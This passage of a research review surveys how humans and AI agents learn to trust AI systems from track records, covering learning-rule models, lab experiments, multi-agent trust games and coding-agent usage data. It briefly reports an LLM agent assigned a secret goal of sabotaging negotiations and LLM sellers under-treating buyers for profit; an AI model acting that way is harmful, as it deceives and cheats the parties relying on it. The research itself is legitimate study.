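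Inattention gives a similar pattern. Someone who ignores every second outcome but updates by the full Bayesian amount on the rest would look Bayesian in the trials where her report changed, yet she would still learn too slowly. Others may leave a report unchanged because they are tired or because a small change does not seem worth entering.

Participants were more likely to change their reports after surprising outcomes. For a participant who believed the AI was 80% accurate, the odds of changing her report were about 2.2 times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. This result fits both explanations, because people notice surprises more easily and a surprise is more likely to move a belief past a rounding point.

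Some participants never changed their reported belief about the AI's accuracy in 30 trials, even though it was about 30 points from the true accuracy at both the start and end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from about 30 points to 21. The AI's results were about as surprising to the participants who never changed their reports as to the others. If these participants delegated less after failures, they had learned something that their reports did not show. Biswas and colleagues did not model beliefs and delegation together, so whether they did remains an open question.

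### Learning rules fitted to individuals

Because an average can hide such differences, some researchers fit a learning rule to each person. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted one to each of 39 people, who completed 100 trials with simulated drones that searched images for threats and rated their trust after every trial. The model is the Beta-Bernoulli rule, except that a success adds *w*<sub>s</sub> to α and a failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to β, instead of 1 each. Each person has their own weights and starting values. For most participants, failures had the larger weight.

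If the drones are right with probability *r*, trust in this model eventually settles at

*r* × *w*<sub>s</sub>/(*r* × *w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *w*<sub>f</sub>).

When failures count twice as much as successes, trust in drones that are right 80% of the time settles at 67%, and more evidence of the same accuracy does not raise it. But participants were rating their trust, so a rating of 67 does not necessarily mean they thought the drones were right 67% of the time.

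Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust ratings from ten initial ratings, one further rating every ten trials and the other participants' data. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models, which they altered to use only the drones' performance. The error rose to 0.085 when they used a new rating only every 25 trials. They called the people who followed the model "Bayesian decision makers", although a Bayesian would give successes and failures equal weight. They called people whose trust kept rising and falling "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed low "disbelievers".

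Professionals also react more to failures than to successes. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, had 50 licensed pharmacists check pills with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Its errors changed their trust ratings by an average of 15.8 points, and its correct answers changed them by 3.0. Much of this difference is compatible with unbiased updating, which would move an estimate of 79% about 3.8 times as far after an error as after a success. The observed ratio was 5.3, so the pharmacists may have given errors some extra weight, though these too were ratings of trust rather than estimates of accuracy. The changes became smaller as the pharmacists gained experience.

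Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight rules for how people learn an automated adviser's reliability, using data from 240 students who classified ships with its help. The students estimated the adviser's reliability after each of 120 or 160 outcomes, and in most groups its true reliability changed without warning. In the rule that fit best overall, the student keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. After each outcome, each estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards that outcome. The student reports the slow estimate, or the fast one if the two are far apart.

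In one group, the average starting estimate was 78%, the learning rates were 3% and 35%, and students switched from the slower estimate to the faster one when the two differed by more than 31 points. After one miss, the estimates are 76% and 51%, so the student reports 76%. After a second miss, they are 73% and 33%, so the student reports 33%. A success then raises them to 74% and 56%, so the student reports 74%. With selective feedback, a user who learned this way might abandon an agent after two misses in a row and never return.

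This two-speed rule fit best in seven of the eight groups. Among students whose data clearly favoured one rule, the plain Beta-Bernoulli rule fit best for at most 9% in any group, and a rule with no learning for 7% to 47%. Guo and Yang's Beta model may have done better because it weights failures separately, they compared it with different models, and their drones' reliability stayed constant. But the two-speed rule also fit best in the group whose adviser was right 75% of the time throughout. Those students did not know that its reliability would stay the same, so they had reason to give recent outcomes more weight.

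### Expectations and appearances

In all these learning rules, the effect of an outcome depends on what the person expected. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports evidence for this from people who used AI advice to detect deepfakes. In its model, their willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed over time and was based on how capable they expected it to be. This result fits both a prediction-error rule and Bayesian updating, which would produce much the same behavior.

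Beliefs can also change when people see no outcome. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan events and showed some of them, chosen at random, an AI's plan. Seeing the plan increased their confidence in the AI, even though the researchers had removed a key step from every plan. The programmer could likewise gain confidence in the agent from fixes that only look thorough.

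Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* rated incorrect recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones even before they learned the outcome. Their trust fell over one series of cases but stayed fairly level over another, so a decline in trust may depend on the particular cases as well as the number of errors.

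An error also lowers trust more when it contradicts the user. In Kim and colleagues' study, trust in the AI fell by about 18 points when it wrongly objected to a pharmacist's correct decision. It fell by about 11 points when the AI silently agreed with a pharmacist who had mistakenly rejected the right drug, though there were few such cases.

### Missing confidence and short records

These experiments measure how fast people learn how often an AI is right. None of them varied how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Learning an AI's overall accuracy is the same as learning how often it is right when it says "90%" only if it always says "90%".

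Stated confidence probably also affects how fast people learn. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty gained more trust when it approved the right drug and lost more when it approved the wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a simple rule for estimating trust in which each outcome counts in proportion to the AI's confidence. An answer at 90% therefore counts 1.8 times as much as one at 50%, whether it is right or wrong. This rule may describe some users, but in the earlier Bayesian example a right answer at 50% was stronger evidence against overconfidence than a right answer at 90%.

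Ten outcomes per task are also too few to show where beliefs end up. People who learn at about half the Bayesian rate may be counting each outcome as half an outcome, in which case they need twice as many outcomes to reach the truth. Or they may be making only half of each change a Bayesian would make, in which case their belief settles halfway between where it started and the truth. The table shows both possibilities for the programmer, who at first expects 90% of fixes to succeed, gives that belief the weight of four outcomes, and then sees 70% succeed.

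| Outcomes seen | Bayesian belief | Each outcome counts as half | Half of each Bayesian step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.7% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| 30 | 72.4% | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 70.8% | 71.5% | 80.4% |

After ten outcomes, the two kinds of slow learner differ by only 4 points, which rounding could hide. Yet if the threshold for delegating is 80%, the first kind has already stopped delegating by then, while the second will never stop. Biswas and colleagues simulated learners and fitted candidate rules to the results to test whether ten-trial records could identify such rules. For learners who gave every outcome reduced weight, this method identified the correct rule only 8% of the time.

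The ship experiments were much longer, and the students' average estimates moved towards the adviser's true reliability but didn't reach it. Because that reliability changed in most groups, the gap could come from slow learning or from having to start again after each change.

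## Experiments with AI agents as the ones who trust

The user relying on an AI's work may be another AI. For example, the programmer's coding agent might hand part of a repair to a second agent and then have to decide whether to check the result. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it supplies a record. Researchers can therefore run the same model with and without its partner's history, which they cannot do with a human participant.

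### Checking a reliable teammate less

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this comparison in a game for four agents. Three of them run the model under test, and the fourth, D, follows a script that determines when it is right. Each agent knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. The team escapes if an agent volunteers a password made of all four correct answers, but a wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it.

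For the other three puzzles, an agent sees only which teammates endorse an answer, not the answer itself. It can accept the endorsement or pay one of its four coins to see the puzzle and solve it. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins.

Chen measures trust by how many fewer checks a model buys when it remembers earlier games than when it doesn't. The no-memory baseline is necessary because some models are more cautious than others to begin with. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought 6.2 checks per game and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.9.

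| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

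Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that reduction was statistically reliable.

These totals include checks on every teammate, so a model could also have reached them by learning that most checks waste coins. Chen answers that models checked more when D had failed. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but Sonnet 4.6 bought 2.2 checks per game whether or not D had failed in the first game. Its total rose, to 2.9, only when D failed twice in a row after three good games.

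Models also differed in whom they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% in its version without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, D's share rose from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept D's share at about a quarter, so they checked teammates that had never failed about as often as D.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. After failing in the first game, D was right in the next ten, and checking declined over those games, but for most models it stayed above the level in teams whose D had never failed. Some extra caution was reasonable. A learner who starts from Beta(1, 1) and counts outcomes would estimate D's failure rate at about 15% after one failure and ten successes, and at about 8% after eleven successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more than four times as often after the first history as after the second, but this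 is not clearly an overreaction, because doubling a risk can be enough to make a check worthwhile.

### Two failures together and two failures apart

Chen also kept the number of failures at two but varied their timing. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Opus 4.6 aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57%. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the shares were 37% and 24%. Clustering the failures led both models to aim a larger share of their checks at D, but the total number of checks was almost the same.

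A learner that only counts outcomes would treat the two schedules alike, and one that discounts old outcomes would be more suspicious after the later failure. Chen suggests that the models represent trust as a short narrative, in which two failures lead to the conclusion "D is unreliable" only if they are adjacent.

Selective feedback could also produce this result. Agents in the game get evidence that D was wrong only when a check contradicts D's answer or a password fails, and a failed password does not reveal which of its four parts was wrong. By game 5, D had been right three times in a row, so the agents may have been checking it less and missed the second failure or blamed someone else. The published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

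The effect is clearest when the failures cluster at the start. Opus 4.6 aimed 55% of its checks at D over the last three games when D had failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 39% when D had failed in games 4 and 5. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and the flawless schedule five times, so differences of this size are uncertain.

GPT-5.1 finished with the most coins in all six schedules and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the fewest. Flash's agents survived only 44% of the time in the games where D failed, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. The game penalises delay heavily, so this result is weak evidence of how much checking is best in other work.

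### Ignoring the record when an answer is in view

Chen's agents could not see D's answers, so they had to judge D by its past. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied models that could see both a peer's past and its current answer. In their first experiment, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. A model saw five past questions with both peers' answers, then had to answer a new question after seeing the peers' answers to it. The history did not show which answers were right, so the model had to grade them itself.

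The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' roles, so the one with the perfect record answered incorrectly and the other answered correctly. A model that trusted the record would follow the wrong peer, and its accuracy should collapse. The table gives the results when the peers also showed their current reasoning.

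| Model and task | Peers as before | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the peers made almost no difference. The models had learned to pick the better of the two current answers, which is a single-turn trust model, and they made little use of the peers' history. They also depended heavily on one of the peers being right. When the peers gave answers without reasoning, swapping them lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in three of the four cases and raised it by 8 in the other, so the history may have had a slight influence. Judging by the percentages, the mathematics test had only 37 questions, so Qwen's drop from 86.5% to 81.1% is a difference of only two answers.

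Training may have caused this neglect. The peer with the good record was also right about the current question, so a model could earn its reward by recognising the better argument, without using the peers' records.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the original history. The model has to write the profiles before it sees the new answers, so it can no longer judge the peers by those answers. In one version, the model must also name the most trustworthy peer at the end of the first stage, and training rewards it for naming the right one.

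| Training method for Qwen 2.5-3B | Mathematics, answers only | Coding, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Coding, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, added reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |

The reward for naming the peer worked only in two-stage training. Adding it to one-stage training reduced accuracy on answers without reasoning to 62.2% in mathematics and 55.4% in coding, because the model had learned to work out the reliable peer's name from the current answers instead of from the history.

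Larger models could use the two-stage method without extra training. In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. With answers only, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 97.8% on general-knowledge questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 90% to 100% on 40 science questions. The lower figures come from models that saw no history, so the gains show that a record helps these larger models, but not that they would have ignored it in a single stage. When the peers were ordinary models trying to help, the gains were smaller, and both Gemini models sometimes did worse.

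With the two-stage method, swapping the peers lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40 points. Because the model was now using the record, it adopted wrong answers from a peer that had previously been reliable. Zhou and colleagues warn that the same could happen if a peer later fails or comes under someone else's control.

### Identifying a saboteur without using the knowledge

An agent can also correctly learn whom to distrust but fail to act on it. Sarker and colleagues ran negotiations in which five agents tried to agree on a deal covering five issues, with four votes needed to pass it. The same agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds each, and one had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score, and it carried only these scores into the next game.

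The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers compared three ways of forming the scores: the beta reputation system with evidence supplied by the model, a fixed rubric, and the model's own criteria. In the setting with two hard bargainers among the honest parties, agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. However, the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement in either setting, compared with agents that had no scores.

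Agents agreed more often when the prompt also explained how to interpret the scores and use them in proposing and voting. With this guidance, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than with no scores. To find out whether better scores or better use of them was responsible, Sarker and colleagues replayed the games, giving agents with guidance the scores that agents without it had formed. The table shows Grok's agreement rates in the setting with one hard bargainer.

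| How Grok formed the scores | Scores only | The same scores with guidance | Scores formed and used with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from using the same scores differently. The researchers define the trust-agreement gap as the agreement a model loses by not using its scores as well as it could. Nobody knows the best possible instructions, so the replay gives only a minimum for the gap. In the table's first row, that minimum is 30.5 points.

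Only about 17 of those 30.5 points depended on having informative scores, because guidance with every score fixed at 50% still produced an agreement rate of 49.0%. The unguided agents also set a low baseline, reaching agreement less often than Grok did with no scores at all (45.5%). With two hard bargainers, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which was not reliable, and guidance did not significantly help Gemini in either setting.

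Judging by the votes, many games failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected an honest party's proposal that met every honest party's minimum. An agent that expects the saboteur to vote no should realise that every other vote is essential. Grok and Gemini made this connection in only 0.8% of such cases, even though the agent casting the deciding vote had usually identified the saboteur.

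### Noticing evidence and acting well on it

Nobody can compute the best move in an open-ended discussion, so it is hard to say how well the negotiators should have done. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by stating all the rules. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as delegating jobs, combining advice and replacing a partner. Each scenario has three decisions, and the prompt gives every probability and cost, so the researchers can calculate which action has the lowest expected cost, including the later benefit of anything the agent learns from it.

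In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being good, with a 90% success rate, and a 30% chance of being weak, with a 30% success rate. A success on the first job raises the chance that the partner is good to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of randomly reassigning the partner's quality, with good and weak equally likely. This lowers the chance that the partner is good to 72.5%, so its chance of success on the last job is 73.5%. A failure on that job would cost 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the 3.5 that a guaranteed backup costs. If the first job had failed, delegating the last one would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the backup would be better.

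| Model | Best action, average over scenario types | All three decisions best | Unnecessary tests bought (of 32) | Paid more at first to learn more (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
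| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

Chu and Huang used 36 pairs of histories to separate noticing evidence from acting well on it. The earlier actions in a pair are identical, but the evidence differs. The best action changes with the evidence in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. Sonnet 5 changed its action in exactly the pairs where it should have, but both of its actions were the best ones in only 31 of the 36 pairs. In one pair, the best response was to keep the default contract after a partner's success and to pay more for a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the performance contract after the success and an unnecessary guarantee after the failure. A measure like Chen's, which records whether caution rises after a failure, would count this as learning but could not show that the models overpaid.

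Most of the models also bought tests they did not need. In one scenario, a team assembling an archive can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before deciding how to use it, but the result would reduce expected later costs by only 0.046. If the team makes the best choices afterwards, its expected total cost is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Six of the seven models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, bought the test.

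A test can reduce later costs only if at least one of its possible results would change a later decision. The models bought 108 unnecessary tests, and 61 of these would have had no expected benefit even if they had been free.

Some of the same models passed up useful evidence when it came from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher expected cost but revealed more about a partner. For example, an agent could follow one adviser's route at an expected cost of 1.860 and learn whether that adviser was right, or reserve two advisers' routes at an expected cost of 1.837 and learn only whether at least one adviser was right. Following one adviser first lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

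Sonnet 5 took the option that was cheaper at first in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Seven of the scenarios had a matching version in which the best first move was to buy an explicit audit, and Sonnet 5 bought it every time. It was willing to pay for information labelled as a check but did not treat delegation as a source of information. With selective feedback, a user with this habit would stop delegating too soon.

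The models still made mistakes when they were given correct beliefs. Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each possible state of their partners. Compared with their earlier choices after the same histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three newly wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but got five newly wrong. Qwen3.8 27B improved from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but largely because more of its replies were in a usable format.

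The prompt stated how reliable partners usually are, so the benchmark tests reasoning from a record more than learning from one. Three decisions are too few to show how a reputation develops, and each model went through each scenario only once.

### Buyers who follow the price

AI buyers had much longer to learn in a market with 16 rounds, and they received no such instructions about how trustworthy sellers were. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had GPT-5.1 play four sellers and four buyers of a service such as a repair. Each buyer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. An expensive treatment solves both kinds, while a cheap one solves only small problems. A buyer earns 10 if the problem is solved and must pay the seller whether or not it is. Staying out of the market earns 1.6.

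A dishonest seller can charge the high price and give everyone the cheap treatment. A buyer sees its own payoff after each round, so it can tell whether its problem was solved. A problem remains unsolved only if the seller under-treated the buyer. In half the conditions, sellers kept the same label throughout, so buyers could avoid one that had cheated them. In the other half, labels changed each round.

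Buyers stayed away at first, but almost all of them entered once prices had fallen, regardless of how sellers had treated them before. Sellers told to maximise their own income under-treated nearly every big problem, whether or not buyers could identify them. Being able to identify these sellers did not protect buyers. As a group, buyers earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could identify sellers and $160 when they could not, compared with about $102 if they had stayed out.

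The mistake in this case was to keep buying. Switching sellers would not have helped, because there was no honest seller to switch to. If sellers never solve big problems, a buyer gets an average of 5 from treatment. After paying the average price of about 4.1, it keeps 0.9, little more than half of what it would get by not buying.

Identifying sellers had a better effect when the prompt gave them no particular goal. Under-treatment fell from nearly 100% to 87% of big problems, and buyers' income rose from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub nevertheless conclude that buyers mostly followed prices and did little to discipline sellers. In the human experiment they used for comparison, reputation was only moderately effective. Identifying sellers reduced under-treatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%, but buyers' average earnings fell slightly.

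In Chen's game, GPT-5.1 reduced its checking more than any other model and concentrated its suspicion on the teammate that had failed. Its market result therefore does not show that it cannot use a track record. Perhaps it gave the sellers' past less weight because it could see prices, as Zhou's small models did when they could see answers. But the tasks, prompts and incentives all differed, so the comparison cannot establish the reason.

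### Asking an agent whether it trusts another

An agent's answer can mislead when it is asked how much it trusts its partner, although asking would be easier than running such games. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) compared what models said about trust with what they did. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now several generations old. To build trust between two copies of a model, they used friendly conversation, prewritten dialogues or a system prompt that described an existing relationship.

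Buyl and colleagues then measured trust in several ways. They gave the model an 18-question scale designed for people in close relationships, had it play investment games with budgets of up to $100,000, and tested whether its partner could talk it out of an opinion. The partner used the same argument each time, so only the relationship differed. Every method of building trust made models easier to persuade. But methods that raised trust on the questionnaire did not reliably raise it in the other tests. Across methods, the correlation between stated trust and behaviour ranged from weak to strongly negative.

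The partner in these tests had no track record, so small talk gave a model no evidence of the partner's reliability, even if the model reported more trust afterwards. Trust scores based on past behaviour can match agents' actions more closely. In Sarker's negotiations, when an offer met an agent's own minimum, the agent was 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it from a party it had scored high than from a party it had scored low. But the agents saw their scores while voting, which may have strengthened the link.

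### Learning about reliability without learning about overconfidence

These experiments differ in what the AI agent can learn from and in how researchers measure trust. None varies a partner's stated confidence independently of the partner's reliability.

| Study | What the agent knows about its partner | How the partner expresses confidence | Measure of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Summary of earlier games | It does not; agents see only endorsements | Paid checks |
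| Zhou and colleagues | Five past answers, unmarked | No stated level | Whose answer the agent follows |
| Sarker and colleagues | Scores from past negotiations | No stated level | Scores, proposals and votes |
| Chu and Huang | Stated rules and some outcomes | Not a factor in the design | Actions compared with the best ones |
| Erlei and Meub | Its own past payoffs and the prices | It does not; sellers post prices | Whether and from whom to buy |
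| Buyl and colleagues | Friendly talk or a described relationship | Not a factor in the design | Questionnaire, investment and persuasion |

The peers in Zhou's experiments use phrases that could suggest different levels of confidence, such as "I'm leaning towards" and "I'd stand by", but the researchers did not treat the wording as a measure of confidence or test whether models responded to it.

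These experiments therefore test whether AI agents learn how reliable a source is, not whether they learn to correct for its overconfidence. Suppose an AI agent had to rely on agents A and B from the earlier example, which are equally accurate but state 90% and 70% confidence. The experiments can't show whether it would learn that A's "90%" means 70%, or keep preferring A because it sounds more confident.

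Software can make this correction without a language model having to learn it. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that statistically fits a separate curve for each agent and subject area to convert stated confidence into expected quality. If an agent often says 90% but reasons inconsistently, the system marks down its later claims. The system fits these curves to scores from another language model, so it would not correct any error that model shares with the agent. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested reported confidence but did not have to interpret it.

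## Observation of AI systems in use

Other evidence on learned trust comes from people who use AI in their own work. Controlled trials can isolate causes but typically last only weeks, while field studies capture real use with less control, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to track people's use of AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most research on AI-assisted decisions ends after a single session.

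### Gig drivers with a scheduling aid

In an early field study, published in 2024, researchers gave a scheduling tool to 51 American drivers for delivery and ride-hailing platforms. The tool recommended hours to work and estimated a driver's earnings from what others had earned at the same times of the week. Drivers could ignore the recommendations, but were to use the tool on seven days within two weeks and rate their trust each day. The researchers chose not to emphasise that the schedule came from an AI, so some drivers may have thought of the tool as an ordinary app.

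Each driver saw one of four presentations of the estimated earnings. The last three columns of the table give fitted values for drivers who earned less than the estimate. The trust questions changed between stages, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Presentation | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Chance of continuing to rely on the tool | Trust after the trial (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
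| Basic estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% | 3.59 |
| More detailed estimate | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% | 3.27 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% | 3.52 |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% | 3.21 |

Showing a range raised drivers' initial trust, but adding cautious wording removed that advantage. By the end, the differences in trust were not reliable. Drivers who saw the cautious wording reported the lowest daily trust, yet they were nearly twice as likely to keep relying on the tool as those who saw the basic estimate. Across all the drivers, whether earnings had matched the estimate reliably predicted continued reliance, but a day's trust rating did not. However, the researchers counted drivers who missed the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool, so this measure mixes reliance with dropping out of the study.

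Trust generally rose from day to day. On the first day, drivers whose earnings at least matched the estimate gave trust ratings about 0.4 points higher than drivers who reported earning less than the estimate. In the fitted model, this difference disappears by the fifth day and then reverses. A reputation model predicts that the difference will shrink as beliefs become firmer, but the reversal is harder to explain as learning. It may be due to dropout, since 18 of the 51 drivers did not complete all seven days and some may have quit after disappointing results.

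Three of the seven drivers interviewed said their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. This fits the laboratory finding that clients favour advisers who start well, although the statistical link between the first day's result and final trust was not reliable.

The tool had no consistent bias for drivers to discover. About 49% of the time, drivers reported earning roughly what it had estimated, while they reported earning more 23% of the time and less 28% of the time. The study therefore shows how presentation affects trust in a roughly unbiased tool, but not whether drivers would learn to discount an overconfident tool's estimates.

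### Later studies of people at work

People may rely less on an algorithm as they gain experience. Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) suggest in *Learning on the Go* that experienced gig workers may find algorithmic recommendations less beneficial, or a poor match for preferences they have since developed. This can happen even if they think the algorithm is as accurate as before. For example, if the programmer got faster at repairs, her threshold for delegating would rise, and she might stop using an agent even though her opinion of its accuracy had not changed.

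*AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making* (He and Xiahou, 2025) registers a plan for a much larger trial, which would follow 8,000 taxi drivers in a Chinese city for about 180 days. Drivers are randomly assigned to a control group or to one of nine combinations of information and training, and app logs record how often they use the AI's recommendations. The registration predates the trial and contains no results. The training and information are meant to correct drivers' beliefs about earnings from different strategies, and belief accuracy is defined by comparing drivers' answers in an initial survey with their actual results. The plan does not mention asking drivers how often they think the AI is right.

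*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* covers the longest period. It analyses the experience of logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* summarises the study as finding that the experts came to trust the system while recognising its imperfections, and that their trust also depended on its transparency and consistency. The study provides evidence about what experienced users value, but it does not measure how their trust changed after particular outcomes.

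*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also followed the same people over time, but in experiments rather than in their jobs. Each of its six studies had three sessions, in which participants rated companies' creditworthiness with an AI built to be more accurate than they were. The researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, *The Confidence Equation*, describes 30 rounds in which participants made an estimate, saw the AI's advice, could revise their answer, and received feedback on accuracy.

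Participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's over time. Because they made these estimates before seeing the advice, they may have been learning how to rate companies rather than how far to trust the AI. They also came to rely more on the advice itself, which is more direct evidence of trust. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

Repeated surveys are also hard to interpret when the technology changes between them. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), ratings of AI's reliability rose across three waves. If the AI respondents used had improved in the meantime, the higher ratings could be accurate even if no one had become better at judging it.

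### How approvals and interruptions change

Coding agents leave a more detailed record of behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic (2025) earlier compared 200,000 transcripts of its employees' sessions from February and August 2025. The table combines the two studies.

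| Measure | Less experience, or earlier | More experience, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approve all actions automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Employees' interventions per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Employees' messages per session | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 (August 2025) |
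| Longest run of actions without human input, on average | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 (August 2025) |

Automatic approval suggests growing trust, whereas more frequent interruptions might suggest the opposite. Anthropic interprets the two together as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. Longer turns could also explain part of the rise in interruptions. If an agent's turns become twice as long and the user steps in just as often per minute, she will interrupt roughly twice the share of turns.

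Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than thinking it is wrong. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to slow, stalled or excessive work, and 7% as cases where users already had enough help to continue by themselves.

Records from other coding agents contain less evidence about experience. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions, summarises two earlier collections. In 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, developers refined their requests as they went and actively managed the agents throughout. In 6,000 sessions with command-line agents, only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Survival is a rough measure of success, because a developer may discard working code after changing her mind or keep code with a fault she has not noticed.

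*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compares developers by their role in a project, using 6,819 accepted code contributions from agents. Core developers engaged more deeply in reviews, while peripheral developers tended to merge contributions even when verification was incomplete. This does not show that experience makes people more careful, because the two groups are different people. The sample also excludes rejected contributions, so it misses many of the cases in which a reviewer decided not to trust an agent.

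### Why checking can fall without learned trust

Each of these patterns has explanations other than users learning how reliable the AI is.

| Evidence | What it compares | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gig drivers in the 2024 study | The same drivers over up to seven days | Dropout, changes in demand for drivers, a bonus for finishing |
| Experienced gig workers | Workers' responses as they gain experience | Greater skill, changed preferences |
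| Logistics experts | Views after years of use | Dissatisfied colleagues may have left, the system may have improved, habit |
| Credit-rating experiments | The same people over three sessions | Learning the task itself |
| Claude Code users | Accounts with different amounts of use | Heavy users differ, changed settings, better models, harder tasks |
| Anthropic employees | Sessions from different months | Better models, different tasks, practice at writing instructions |
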